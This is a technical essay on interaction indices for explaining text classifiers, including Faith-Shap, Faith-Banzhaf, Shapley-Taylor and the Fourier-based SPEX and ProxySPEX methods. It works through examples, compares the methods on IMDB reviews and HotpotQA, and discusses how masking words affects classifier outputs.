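The score for "bad" turns negative once pairs have their own scores. In a fit with single words only, its Banzhaf value was 0.35, because that value included half of the +3 that "bad" produces together with "not". With a separate score for the pair, "bad" gets −0.7, which is much closer to how the classifier treats the word on its own and easier to accept for a reader who expects "bad" to be negative. Adding pair scores also makes the fit much more accurate, since the best fit with single words only has an R² of 31 percent.

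Adding half the sum of a word's pair scores to its individual score recovers its Banzhaf value from Faith-Banzhaf (−0.7 + 1.05 = 0.35) and its Shapley value from Faith-Shap (−0.76 + 0.96 = 0.2). This holds for any classifier when ℓ = 2.

Faith-Banzhaf scores also add up when two words merge. If "not" and "bad" become one unit, its score is 1.8, the sum of the two word scores and the pair score (−0.2 − 0.7 + 2.7). The Möbius formulas show that this equality, too, always holds at order two. Under Faith-Shap, the unit scores 1.7, but the three separate scores add up to 1.62.

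### Why the usual axioms stop being enough

For single words, linearity, symmetry, dummy and efficiency leave only the Shapley value. They no longer single out one index when pairs get scores as well, and a simple case shows why. By linearity, it is enough to know the scores for an output that is 1 when t particular words are all visible and 0 otherwise. By dummy, no other word matters. By symmetry, each of the t words gets the same score x, and each pair of them gets the same score y. If the explanation has only single words, efficiency means that t·x = 1, so x is 1/t. If it also has pairs, efficiency means that

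t·x + [t(t−1)/2]·y = 1,

which is one equation with two unknowns. For three words, x = 1/3 with y = 0 would do. So would x = 0 with y = 1/3, or x = −1/6 with y = 1/2.

Every proposal therefore adds something. Grabisch and Roubens added their rule for merged words, known as the recursive axiom, and gave up efficiency.

Dhamdhere and colleagues kept efficiency and added the interaction distribution axiom. In the case above, it gives a score of zero to any group that is smaller than both t and ℓ, so x = 0 and the pairs share the whole output. The resulting Shapley-Taylor index has two parts. A group smaller than ℓ gets its Möbius coefficient. A group of exactly ℓ words gets

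Σ (ℓ/n) × [1/C(n−1, t)] × (discrete derivative of the group at T),

where t is now the number of words in T, and the sum runs over all kept sets T of the other words. The name comes from the Taylor series, which approximates a function by its derivatives at one point plus a remainder. Here the point is the fully masked text, and the largest groups absorb the remainder.

Dhamdhere and colleagues tried the index on 100 test sentences with a convolutional network trained on film reviews. In "Aficionados of the whodunit won't be disappointed", the negation accounts for 0.778 of the total change in output. Calculating the index for all the words required too much computation, so they first used another method to select the influential ones.

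Tsai and colleagues object that the axiom gives smaller groups too little credit. A word's Shapley-Taylor score depends on a text with one visible word, and the rest of the review has no influence on it. They also consider both added axioms less natural than the original four. They instead require the scores to be the best fit for some weighting μ. They show that if all the weights are finite, linearity, symmetry and dummy leave only two numbers free: the total weight of the kept sets that contain a given word, and the total weight of those that contain a given pair. Generalised 2-efficiency sets these to 1/2 and 1/4, which gives Faith-Banzhaf. Efficiency requires infinite weights on the full and the fully masked text, and Faith-Shap is the only index of this kind that also satisfies linearity, symmetry and dummy.

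All five indices satisfy linearity, symmetry and dummy. They differ as follows:

| Index | Efficiency | 2-efficiency | What else fixes it | Weight on D(p) for a pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | no | no | recursive axiom | 1 |
| Banzhaf interaction | no | yes | recursive axiom | all at p = 1/2 |
| Shapley-Taylor | yes | no | interaction distribution | 2(1−p) |
| Faith-Shap | yes | no | best fit | 6p(1−p) |
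| Faith-Banzhaf | no | yes | best fit | all at p = 1/2 |

(2-efficiency here is the generalised form, and for Faith-Banzhaf the paper states it only for the largest groups in the explanation.)

The last column assumes ℓ = 2 and uses D(p), the pair's expected discrete derivative when each other word stays visible with probability p. Faith-Shap is a compromise between the two older indices. It averages over all values of p, as the Shapley interaction index does, but puts most of the weight near one half. With larger ℓ, the weight for the largest groups concentrates further around one half, so their Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf scores get closer. Shapley-Taylor gives more weight to texts with few visible words.

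Another game from the same paper shows the effect on signs. Eleven relatives can each build a wind turbine, and the cost per turbine falls as more of them join. Anyone who takes part alone uses a turbine that the family already owns and pays nothing. The relatives should therefore interact positively, except that two people acting without the others lose the free turbine, which makes their discrete derivative about −4.2. That one case has a weight of 2/11 in Shapley-Taylor, 1/10 in the Shapley interaction index, 1/22 in Faith-Shap and 1/512 in both Banzhaf indices. The pair scores are −0.29, −0.12, 0.07 and 0.09. (Tsai and colleagues write that only the Banzhaf indices capture the benefit of cooperation, but by their own figures Faith-Shap does too.)

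### Does efficiency matter for an explanation?

Tsai and colleagues argue that the interaction scores of all groups should add up to a fixed total. They cite the majority votes that Dhamdhere and colleagues studied, where the output never exceeds 1 but the total of the Shapley interaction scores grows in magnitude without limit as voters are added. This total also changes sign from one number of voters to the next.

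But efficient scores can be just as surprising. Dhamdhere and colleagues consider an output that counts how many of three words are visible and adds c when all three are. They expect each word to score 1 and each pair c/3, as Shapley-Taylor gives. They object to a correction of the Shapley scores that makes the word scores negative when c is large. Faith-Shap does the same here, giving each word 1 − c/6 and each pair c/2. (Dhamdhere and colleagues print 1 − c/3 for the corrected word score, but their formula also gives 1 − c/6.) The strange word scores do make Faith-Shap more accurate. It is off by c/6 on every text with one or two visible words, whereas Shapley-Taylor is right with one word and off by c/3 with two.

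Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025) give a broader defence of efficiency in *Beyond Shapley Values*. They think the other Shapley axioms do little to justify an explanation of a model, but they would keep efficiency because it connects the scores to the number the analyst set out to explain. They also think the choice of value function, such as how to mask a word, matters more than the rule for sharing out the result. Their case for efficiency is a good argument for using an efficient index, but it gives no reason to choose Faith-Shap over Shapley-Taylor or the n-Shapley values, which are also efficient.

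*Probably Approximate Shapley Fairness with Applications in Machine Learning* (2022) cites two objections to efficiency from earlier work, that it is hard to verify in machine learning and that it makes no sense to distribute voting power among features. The first hardly applies to a masked review, where two runs of the classifier are enough to verify efficiency. The second is more serious. When partners divide a payoff, all the money has to go to someone, but no word in a review has a claim to a share. An analyst usually wants to know what the classifier would do if the text were different, and efficiency guarantees the right answer for only two of the 2ⁿ possible texts.

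The ten-word Dickens quotation shows how much this can matter. With ℓ = 2, the two indices predict:

| Words visible | True output | Faith-Shap | Faith-Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| 9 | 0 | 0.65 | 0.04 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0 | −0.18 | 0.00 |

Faith-Banzhaf fits 1,023 of the 1,024 texts almost perfectly but is wrong on the full quotation, the only text that a person wrote. Faith-Shap is right on the full quotation, but it wrongly implies that the classifier still half recognises the quotation with a word missing. Pair scores can't describe this classifier, even when efficiency makes them add up to the correct value for the full text.

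Still, the analyst is explaining the full text, so an error there matters more than an error on a random fragment. An exact match on a row of placeholders matters much less. Anyone who prefers Faith-Banzhaf can run the classifier on the full text and report the difference between its output and Faith-Banzhaf's prediction, which is −0.375 for "not bad, not boring". A large difference suggests that the explanation needs bigger groups.

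However, including bigger groups changes the scores of smaller ones, as it does in Shapley-Taylor. The Faith-Shap score of "not bad" is 2.64 when pairs are the largest groups, 3.24 when triples are, and 3 when the explanation includes all four words. In *KernelSHAP-IQ*, Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024) count this as a disadvantage because it makes explanations with different maximum group sizes hard to relate. They prefer n-Shapley values, because the underlying Shapley interaction scores stay the same when bigger groups are included. They also prove that the Shapley interaction scores of pairs, like Faith-Shap scores, solve a weighted regression, in which the pairs extend the prediction given by the single-word Shapley values. They conjecture a similar result for larger groups and support it numerically. Being a best fit is therefore less distinctive of Faith-Shap than it seemed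 in 2022.

### The experiment on shortened reviews

Tsai and colleagues tested Faith-Shap on IMDB reviews cut to their first two sentences. The classifier was a version of BERT with 82 percent accuracy on these shortened texts. They masked words by deleting them and used the predicted probability of a positive review as v.

One experiment measured how many classifier runs it takes to estimate the scores of word pairs with an average squared error below 0.001. It used 50 texts of 15 words each, short enough to run the classifier on all 32,768 subsets of the words and calculate the true scores. The scores of the 105 pairs in each text were then estimated from smaller samples of these subsets, and the estimation was repeated with 20 random seeds. The same experiment was run on a model with 17 features that predicts whether a bank's marketing calls succeed.

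| Index | Runs needed, reviews | Runs needed, bank data |
|---|---|---|
| Faith-Shap | 887 | 894 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 2,781 | 7,368 |
| Shapley interaction | 3,960 | 10,422 |

An average squared error of 0.001 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.03. This is accurate enough to find a review's strongest pairs, which mostly score between 0.25 and 0.8, but not to rank the many pairs that score below 0.1.

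The estimation methods explain much of the difference in computation. For Faith-Shap, Tsai and colleagues solved the regression on a random sample of kept sets, with a Lasso penalty that pushes small scores to zero, so every classifier output helps to estimate every score. For the other two indices, they sampled random orders of the words. With the Shapley interaction index, each random order provides information only about pairs of words that are adjacent in it, which are 14 of the 105 pairs in a 15-word text.

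Later papers introduced better estimators for the Shapley interaction index. The method in *SHAP-IQ* (2023) uses each output to update all the scores, and it beat the earlier methods in the paper's tests. In one film review, it found strong positive interactions between "is" and "not" and between "not" and "bad". Fumagalli and colleagues then used their regression result to estimate Shapley interactions, much as Tsai and colleagues had estimated Faith-Shap, and improved on existing methods. The 3,960 runs therefore fairly reflect how much computation the index needed in 2022, but they are not a good reason to avoid it now.

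Tsai and colleagues also looked at individual reviews, with 4,000 sampled kept sets for each. These are three of the pairs they found:

| Text | Pair | Score | BERT's classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I have Never forgot this movie" | Never, forgot | 0.818 | positive |
| "The only good element is that…" | only, good | −0.375 | negative |
| "I got a headache instead" | headache, instead | 0.396 | negative |

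"Never" and "forgot" have negative scores individually, −0.163 and −0.254, so this is the same pattern as in "not bad". "Good" is positive alone, but "only good" implies that everything else in the film was bad. The positive score for "headache" and "instead" comes from the same overlap between two negative words as in "stopped" and "mediocre". Part of that effect comes from using a probability as the output, because a probability that is already near zero can't fall much further. The interaction might well be smaller with a logit.

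The exact scores call for some caution because the paper's appendix lists different scores for the same reviews, except for "Never forgot". The appendix gives −0.243 for "Only good" and 0.252 for "headache instead". The Lasso penalty also shrinks the estimates, so they aren't quite the Faith-Shap scores that the formula defines.

The choice of index made little difference to which pair came first. In four of the five reviews that Tsai and colleagues print, Faith-Shap, Shapley-Taylor and the Shapley interaction index all ranked the same pair first. In the fifth, Faith-Shap and Shapley-Taylor ranked "appalling waste" first, while the Shapley interaction index ranked it second, behind "tried" and "watch". The pair "tried" and "watch" is not among the top 15 for the other two indices, so its high rank may be sampling noise. Integrated Hessians, a method based on the network's second derivatives,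 gave different results, with most of its highest scores going to punctuation marks in several reviews.

The experiment does not compare Shapley weights with Banzhaf weights on text. Tsai and colleagues did not time Faith-Banzhaf on the reviews, and their lists of pairs omit both Faith-Banzhaf and the Banzhaf interaction index. Faith-Banzhaf would probably have needed a similar number of runs to Faith-Shap, because it uses the same regression and samples the sets of words to keep in a simpler way.

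Length is the bigger obstacle for both. A regression with pairs has 121 unknown scores for a 15-word text, including the constant. A 200-word review has 19,900 pairs and about 1.3 million triples. Kang and colleagues later compared methods by how well they predict the output on randomly masked texts. High-order Faith-Banzhaf scores did well on short reviews, but the computation they required rose rapidly with length.

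## SPEX and ProxySPEX on movie reviews of up to 2,000 words

Most of the word groups that Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf score have almost no effect on the classifier. SPEX, which Kang and colleagues published in 2025, looks only for the few groups with a large effect. It combines them into a surrogate, a short formula that predicts the classifier's output on any masked version of one text. For reviews of more than 500 words, the surrogate had fewer than 90 terms on average. Each term is a Fourier coefficient, which is a Banzhaf interaction on a different scale.

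### Fourier coefficients and the two indices

The Fourier transform of a sound breaks it down into regular waves. For masked texts, the counterpart of a wave is the *parity* of a group of words, which is +1 when an even number of the group's words are visible and −1 when an odd number are. Every value function is a weighted sum of parities:

v(S) = Σ F(T) × (parity of T when the words in S are visible)

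The sum runs over all groups T, including the empty one, and the weight F(T) is the Fourier coefficient of T. It is half the result of subtracting the classifier's average output over all texts with an odd number of T's words visible from its average output over all texts with an even number visible.

For a single word, "even" means masked and "odd" means visible, so the coefficient is the word's Banzhaf value times −1/2. For a pair, the even texts contain both words or neither, and the odd texts contain exactly one. These are the plus and minus terms of the discrete derivative, so the coefficient is a quarter of the pair's Banzhaf interaction. The general rule, with |S| for the number of words in S, is

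Banzhaf interaction index of S = (−2)^|S| × F(S)

Kang and colleagues derive it from the Möbius coefficients a(T), which equal (−2)^|T| times the sum of F(R) over all groups R that contain T. The Banzhaf index adds up a(T)/2^(|T|−|S|) over all T that contain S, so the powers of two that depend on T cancel and leave only plus and minus signs. F(R) then occurs once for every group T that contains S and is contained in R, with a plus sign if T has an even number of words and a minus sign if it has an odd number. When R is larger than S, there are as many plus signs as minus signs, so F(R) cancels and only the F(S) term remains.

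The invented classifier for "not bad, not boring" has these coefficients:

| Group | Fourier coefficient | Factor | Banzhaf interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each "not" | −0.425 | −2 | 0.85 |
| Each adjective | −0.175 | −2 | 0.35 |
| Each "not" with its own adjective | 0.675 | 4 | 2.70 |
| Any other pair | −0.075 | 4 | −0.30 |
| Any three words | 0.075 | −8 | −0.60 |
| All four words | −0.075 | 16 | −1.20 |

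*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) prints the rule as −2F(S) for groups of every size, but that is correct only for single words. For "not bad", this formula would give −1.35 instead of 2.7, so it is presumably a misprint.

The Shapley interaction index has no such one-to-one link. Kang and colleagues show that it is

Shapley interaction index of S = (−2)^|S| × Σ F(R)/(|R|−|S|+1)

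where R runs over S itself and every larger group with two, four, six or any other even number of further words. The Shapley value of "bad" therefore uses the word's own coefficient and those of the three triples that contain it, which gives −2 × (−0.175 + 3 × 0.075/3) = 0.2. For "not bad" the score is 4 × (0.675 − 0.075/3) = 2.6. (A summary table in the SPEX paper omits the factor −2 from the Shapley value, but the derivation includes it.)

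The restriction to even numbers follows from D(p), the expected discrete derivative when each other word stays visible with probability p. A coefficient with k further words enters D(p) with the factor (1−2p)ᵏ. The Banzhaf index is D(1/2), where this factor is zero for every k above zero, so only one term remains. The Shapley index averages D(p) over all p from 0 to 1. The factor averages to zero for odd k, because its values for p below 1/2 cancel those for p above 1/2, and to 1/(k+1) for even k.

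Katar gives the same identity for Banzhaf interactions. This implies that the number of independent interaction patterns across a cut in a sentence differs by at most two when counted with Banzhaf interactions instead of Möbius coefficients. With Shapley interactions, the difference has no fixed limit and can grow with the number of words.

The squares of the Fourier coefficients, leaving out the empty group's, add up to the variance of the classifier's output over all masked texts. In the example, the four single words account for 31 percent of the variance, the two negated phrases for 66 percent and the nine other groups for less than 4 percent. A surrogate with only a constant and the six coefficients for the single words and negated phrases therefore has an R² of 96 percent. Dropping the other nine coefficients doesn't change the best values for these six, so Faith-Banzhaf also amounts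 to keeping all coefficients for groups of up to ℓ words and discarding the rest.

### How SPEX finds the large coefficients

SPEX depends on *sparsity*, meaning that a few Fourier coefficients are large and the rest are close to zero. Kang's group tried a method based on sparse Möbius coefficients in 2024, but according to the 2025 paper, it fails in practice because it amplifies noise. The Möbius coefficient of five words is a signed sum of 32 individual outputs, so small irregularities in those outputs accumulate. A Fourier coefficient is an average over all masked texts, so the irregularities mostly cancel.

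A classifier can be sparse in its Möbius form but not in its Fourier form. The classifier that recognises the ten-word Dickens quotation has a single nonzero Möbius coefficient, but all 1,024 of its Fourier coefficients have the same size, 1/1,024. SPEX searches for a small number of large Fourier coefficients, so it would not work on this classifier.

Since nobody can compute 2ⁿ coefficients for a long text, SPEX chooses its masks so that a limited number of classifier runs exposes the large ones:

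1. Give each word a random code of eight binary digits. For each of the 256 possible eight-digit numbers, make one masked text, in which a word is visible if its code and the number have an odd number of 1s in common.
2. Run the classifier on the 256 texts and take the Fourier transform of the outputs. This gives 256 totals, or bins. Each is the sum of F(T) over all groups T whose words' codes combine to the same eight digits.
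3. Repeat the runs with a selected set of words flipped, so that visible words become masked and masked words visible. A coefficient changes sign if its group contains an odd number of the flipped words. Over many such sets, the pattern of signs in a bin identifies the group.
4. Subtract each identified coefficient from all the bins it belongs to, and look again for bins that now have one dominant coefficient.

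The second step mixes an astronomical number of coefficients into 256 bins, which works because most of the coefficients are negligible. If 100 are large, on average about two thirds of these will be in a bin with no other large coefficient. SPEX also repeats the whole procedure with three independent sets of random codes, so two large coefficients that share a bin in one set will probably be in different bins in another.

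The third step uses an error-correcting code, which in digital communications lets a receiver restore a message after some of its digits have changed on the way. Here the message is the list of words in the group, and the changed digits are signs that came out wrong because smaller coefficients in the same bin interfered. Kang and colleagues use a classic type, the BCH code, to decide which words to flip. In their setting, the basic decoder succeeds if the number of words in the group plus the number of wrong signs is at most five. A second decoder tries several likely corrections and can correct more errors.

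With three sets of codes, SPEX needs 16,128 runs for a text of 8 to 11 words and 43,008 for one of about 1,000 to 2,000 words. The number of runs grows slowly because 55 flips are enough to identify a group among nearly 2,000 words.

### Boosted trees in ProxySPEX

Tens of thousands of runs are practical with a small sentiment classifier, but not with a large language model. ProxySPEX needs about a tenth as many runs for equally accurate explanations because it uses a second regularity. Butler and colleagues found that large coefficients tend to form a hierarchy, in which a group of three words with a large coefficient usually contains pairs with large coefficients too. They ran SPEX on reviews and captioned images until its R² exceeded 0.9, then listed the groups with the largest coefficients. For each group, they checked how many of the smaller groups formed by removing one word were also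 on the list. On average, more than 80 percent were. SPEX doesn't build large groups out of smaller ones, so its search method can't have produced this result.

ProxySPEX masks words at random, runs the model on the masked texts, and trains *gradient-boosted trees* to predict the outputs. These are small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. A decision tree suits a hierarchy because it first splits the texts by a word that matters on its own, then splits each branch by a word that matters in that branch.

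The Fourier coefficients of a tree can be computed from the bottom up. For example, suppose a tree for the phrase "not bad" alone predicts 0 when neither word is present, −0.5 for "not", −1 for "bad" and 1.5 for both. In the branch without "not", the constant is −0.5 and the coefficient of "bad" is 0.5. In the branch with "not", they are 0.5 and −1. At the split on "not", averaging the two branches gives the coefficients of the groups without "not", which are 0 for the constant and −0.25 for "bad". Half the difference between the branches gives the coefficients of the same groups with "not" added, which are −0.5 for "not" and 0.75 for "not bad". Multiplying 0.75 by four gives 3, the correct Banzhaf interaction for this phrase.

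Butler and colleagues add up the coefficients of all the trees and keep the largest. About 200 were enough for a review. They then refit these coefficients to the original outputs if doing so reduces the cross-validation error.

The ProxySPEX sentiment experiment used 20 IMDB reviews of 256 to 512 words and DistilBERT, a smaller and faster version of BERT. For a 300-word review, the number of runs tested ranged from about 4,900 to 19,700. The saving in time was smaller than the saving in runs because training the trees also takes time. Time fell about threefold for DistilBERT and about fivefold for a larger model that matches images with captions.

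The trees are less suitable when a group of words matters but none of its parts does. If masking either of two words makes no difference on average, splitting on one of them first doesn't improve a tree's fit, even if the words interact strongly. In a simulation with ten random groups of five words and no effects from smaller groups, the boosted trees did badly. Thies and colleagues also object that ProxySPEX returns the interactions of the trees, not those of the model. Their method, ProxySHAP, can correct part of this difference and had lower errors.

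### The comparison on 160 reviews

Kang and colleagues compared SPEX with older methods on 152 IMDB reviews and 8 from SST, sorted by length into eight groups of 20. The classifier was again DistilBERT. They replaced masked words with the placeholder for unknown words and took the logit for "positive" as the output. Every method had the same number of classifier runs to learn from. They then tested its predictions on 10,000 new masked versions of each review, in which each word stayed visible with probability one half. These are the average R² values:

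| Words | SPEX | Banzhaf | SHAP | Faith-Banzhaf, pairs | Faith-Shap, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–15 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| 16–31 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| 32–63 | 0.93 | 0.68 | −0.25 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 64–127 | 0.87 | 0.66 | −1.17 | – | – |
| 128–255 | 0.82 | 0.63 | −3.94 | – | – |
| 256–511 | 0.76 | 0.62 | −6.77 | – | – |
| 512–1,023 | 0.73 | 0.61 | −4.78 | – | – |
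| 1,024–2,047 | 0.71 | 0.59 | −17.31 | – | – |

SHAP here means Shapley values estimated with KernelSHAP. Dashes mark lengths at which the pair methods required too much computation. Ignoring the words and always predicting the average output would give an R² of 0, so a negative value means the explanation did worse than that.

The table is good evidence for interactions between words. At every length, SPEX's R² is 0.12 to 0.25 higher than that of single-word Banzhaf values, which are the best possible single-word scores on this measure. LIME's R² was always within 0.01 of that of the Banzhaf values.

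SPEX's advantage over the pair and triple methods is smaller and less consistent. On reviews of 16 to 31 words, Faith-Banzhaf with triples reached 0.98, slightly above SPEX. Kang and colleagues also tested HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset that requires combining sentences from several Wikipedia articles. On inputs of 32 to 63 sentences, Faith-Banzhaf with pairs scored 0.59 and SPEX 0.57. The main benefit of SPEX is that it can handle long texts at all.

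SPEX's results on the longest reviews call for some caution. It kept an average of 370 coefficients for the shortest reviews and 82 for the longest, so nearly all the words in a 1,500-word review got no score. The classifier may be part of the reason. The standard version of DistilBERT accepts at most 512 tokens, so the later words in those reviews probably had no effect on its output.

### Why the measure favors Banzhaf values

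The gap between Banzhaf values and SHAP stands out most in the table, but it is the least useful result for choosing between methods. The test measures squared error on uniformly random masked texts. Banzhaf values minimise exactly this error, so no other single-word scores can do better on the test, apart from errors in estimation. The same holds for Faith-Banzhaf against Faith-Shap with groups of the same size. Kang and colleagues fitted the Banzhaf values to the same kind of random texts they used for testing, whereas KernelSHAP gave most weight to texts that were nearly intact or nearly empty.

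They call SHAP's decline unsurprising, because Shapley values are meant to add up to the full output and not to predict the output on masked texts. But that doesn't explain how a method can score −17. There are at least two plausible causes, and neither necessarily means that the words are ranked badly.

One difference is the constant term. Efficiency forces the average Shapley prediction on texts with half the words visible to be the midpoint between the outputs on the fully masked and the full text. If the classifier's real average on such texts differs, every prediction is off by the same amount. In "not bad, not boring", the midpoint is 0.9 but the real average is −0.075. The exact Shapley values have an R² of −0.40, compared with 0.31 for Banzhaf values with a fitted constant. With the best constant, the Shapley R² rises to 0.29, so nearly the whole gap comes from the constant, which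 does not measure the importance of any word.

The same mismatch could lower R² far more in a long review. With 1,500 words, about 95 percent of the random texts contain between 712 and 788 of them. The outputs may vary little across such similar texts, and R² divides the error by that variation.

The other cause is estimation error, which adds up across 1,500 scores. If every score is off by about 0.05 in a random direction, a prediction is typically off by about 1. Kang and colleagues fitted the Banzhaf values with ridge regression, which shrinks the scores to limit such errors, and chose the amount of shrinkage by cross-validation. They describe no comparable step for KernelSHAP. An estimate of the Shapley-Taylor index with triples came out at 0.81 on the shortest reviews but −710.85 on reviews of 16 to 31 words, presumably because of estimation error rather than the index itself.

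Averaging makes the extreme numbers even harder to interpret because R² has no lower limit. If 19 reviews in a group of 20 had an R² of zero and the other had −346, the group's average would be −17.3.

On the shortest reviews, the gap between 0.84 and 0.62 comes mostly from the difference between the two kinds of fit, including their constants. Estimation error can hardly explain it, because a text of up to 14 words has at most 16,384 masked versions, and the number of runs exceeded that. When pairs of words also get scores, the gap shrinks to 0.03, and with groups of up to four words, both Faith-Banzhaf and Faith-Shap reach 1.00.

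The pair versions sometimes differ much more. On HotpotQA texts of 8 to 15 sentences, Faith-Banzhaf with pairs had an R² of 0.63 and Faith-Shap had −19.14. Again, there were more model runs than possible masked versions for most of these texts. The output measured how likely the model was to produce its original answer. It may be very different when every sentence is masked, and Faith-Shap has to match the output in that case exactly.

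This is a sound reason to use Banzhaf values to predict what a classifier does with half of a review missing, but a weak one to use them to explain why it judged the complete review as it did. The measure comes from *Trade-off Between Efficiency and Consistency for Removal-based Explanations* (2022), which also fits explanations to masked texts close to the original input. Errors are easier to keep small on such texts, but explanations of two similar inputs may then be slightly inconsistent. The table would have been more useful with a test on reviews missing only a few words.

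### Removing the most influential words

Kang and colleagues' second test comes closer to this. They used each method's explanation to find the three to seven words whose removal should change the output most. They then masked those words and measured the actual change as a fraction of the original output.

The design of this test does not favor Banzhaf values, because texts with so few words missing have almost no weight in the Banzhaf regression of a longer review. The constant doesn't matter, since a method with one score per word only has to rank the words correctly.

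On sentiment reviews of 32 to 63 words, SPEX had a higher R² than the methods that score pairs of words, including Faith-Banzhaf, Faith-Shap and Shapley-Taylor, but found influential words only about as well. On reviews of 64 to 127 words, where the pair methods were no longer feasible, it beat LIME, SHAP and the Banzhaf values. Removing a handful of words changed the logit by about 0.8 to 1.4 times its original value in the shorter reviews and 1.2 to 2.2 times in the longer ones, so its sign often reversed.

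SPEX beat every other method on HotpotQA and on DROP, a set of questions that require counting, sorting or arithmetic with the contents of a paragraph. But the changes on these datasets were only about 1 percent of the original output or less, so the ranking is little evidence of practical usefulness. In their discussion of the test, Kang and colleagues compare SPEX with all the other methods but do not rank SHAP against the Banzhaf values, the comparison most relevant to choosing between those two.

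Butler and colleagues ran the same kind of test for ProxySPEX and found that the words it chose changed the output over 20 percent more than those chosen by a Lasso regression with one score per word. Because they fitted the Lasso to texts with randomly masked words, its scores are in effect penalised estimates of Banzhaf values. So this result, too, shows the advantage of interactions over single words, but does not show that one weighting is better than another.

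ProxySPEX leaves out SHAP because SPEX's experiments had found it much less faithful than the Lasso, with R² below zero. That is reasonable for a test of R² but not for the removal test, because an explanation with a badly wrong constant can still rank the right words first.

### Matching sentences that people had marked

HotpotQA allows a different check because people have marked the sentences needed to answer each question. Kang and colleagues took the ten strongest interactions from each method, calculated the share of marked sentences in each interaction, and averaged the ten shares. They compared SPEX with Faith-Banzhaf and Faith-Shap, both with groups of up to three sentences.

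| Model runs | SPEX's lead in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 1,344 | 8.8 |
| 5,376 | 9.2 |
| 21,504 | 6.2 |

SPEX came close to its best result with few runs, while the other two methods improved more slowly. Even the best rates were only around 30 percent, far below the maximum. A perfect score is impossible because the test counts ten groups and three marked sentences form only seven.

A low rate may not be the explanation's fault. The marks show what a person needs in order to answer, but the model, a three-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, may have relied on other sentences or on what it learned in training. The test has an advantage over R² because it favors neither Banzhaf nor Shapley weights. But it rewards explanations that look sensible to people, even if they describe the model incorrectly.

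One example had 128 sentences and a question about the magazine that nominated the actor George Rainsford for an award in 2017: on which day of the week does it come out? The answer required one sentence about the nomination and two about the magazine, *TV Choice*. SPEX ranked these three as the strongest three-sentence interaction. A regression would have had to estimate scores for 341,376 triples to find it.

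### Changing the words instead of masking them

The most convincing check of a SPEX explanation used an altered trolley problem instead of masking. Kang and colleagues gave the problem to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI language model from 2024. In the usual version, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people unless someone pulls a lever to divert it. In theirs, the trolley is heading away from the people and pulling the lever could strain a muscle, so the statement "you should not pull the lever" is true. The model answered "false" 92.1 percent of the time.

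SHAP gave the most negative scores to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a strong negative interaction among four words: both occurrences of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever". This suggests that the model matched the text to the famous puzzle and gave the usual answer without accounting for the change.

Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026) report in *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* that replacing "trolley" with "tram" or "streetcar" made little difference, but replacing all four words with synonyms reduced the error rate to almost zero. SHAP had identified words that mattered only in combination with others. The comparison would be stronger with a control, such as replacing four words that SPEX scored as unimportant, since four replacements alter a text more than two.

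A smaller experiment with the Llama model supports the same conclusion. The model answered the altered problem correctly only 11.8 percent of the time. SPEX gave negative scores to many words in the last sentence, about the physical strain, and found a strong interaction among the words "you haven't yet". This was unexpected because the sentence gives another reason not to pull the lever. When Kang and colleagues deleted the sentence, accuracy rose to 20.8 percent.

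## Weighted Banzhaf interactions and the choice of how much text to keep

When Kang and colleagues replaced "trolley" with "tram", the result was still a text that a person could have written, but masking rarely produces such a text. Banzhaf scores for a long review depend mostly on half-masked versions, which few classifiers were trained on, and Shapley scores depend partly on nearly empty versions. The *weighted* Banzhaf interaction lets the analyst choose how much of the text to keep.

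### How classifiers react to masked text

A classifier returns an output for any masked text, but that output may have little to do with what the classifier learned. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, give the example of a BERT model trained to judge the sentiment of single words. A word's score is the model's output on that word minus its output on the mask token. Because the mask token never appeared in the sentiment training, the output on it depends largely on arbitrary factors such as the random initialization. For a one-word text, the Shapley and Banzhaf values both equal this difference, so these factors affect both values.

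Hase and colleagues also compared five ways of removing words. They trained BERT and RoBERTa on SST-2 (sentences from film reviews) and SNLI (pairs of sentences, where the model judges whether one follows from the other), then removed 20, 50 or 80 percent of the tokens at random. They removed the same tokens with every method, so any difference in accuracy came from the method. The best methods were the mask token and the attention mask, a setting that makes the network ignore a position. When tokens were replaced with zeros, BERT's accuracy on SST-2 was up to 10.45 points lower than with the mask token. Averaging over plausible substitute words was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method.

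Accuracy is an imperfect measure of how strange a text looks to a classifier, though. Plausible substitutes probably give the most natural texts of the five methods, but they can add their own sentiment. Lu (2025), in *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations*, shows this with the review "plot is fun but confusing", which a BERT classifier judged negative. Replacing "confusing" with "brief" gave a probability of 0.03 for "negative", while replacing it with "vague" gave 0.71. In the "brief" version, changing "plot" to "practice" raised the probability to 0.51. An analyst who used "brief" and "practice" as substitutes would conclude that "plot" makes the review much less negative, although Lu's reference ranking lists "plot" as the second most important word for the negative prediction.

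A language model's output on a text made up entirely of placeholders can vary widely with the placeholder and the length of the text. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) compares a model's outputs on rows of mask tokens and rows of padding tokens, which normally fill up short inputs. With one token, the output was 1.36 for mask and 1.40 for padding. With 100 tokens, it was 0.07 for mask and 1.12 for padding. Shapley values are efficient, meaning they sum to the output on the full text minus the output on the placeholders. Switching from mask tokens to padding would therefore lower their total by 1.05 for a text of 100 tokens.

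Researchers disagree about whether replacing a word with a mask token removes its meaning without making the input unnatural. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) argues that it does for large language models. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) limits this claim to models that learned to fill in mask tokens during training. Models that only predict the next word never learned to treat zeros or padding as missing information. The second view is more convincing because a model can only learn what a placeholder means from examples.

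Training a model with mask tokens doesn't make them neutral either. *Masks Can Be Distracting* (2025) reports an experiment on diffusion language models, which generate text by filling in masked positions. When 50 mask tokens were added to the input, they affected the predictions more than the real words did, as measured by gradients. In one family of models, however, this sensitivity did not come with worse performance.

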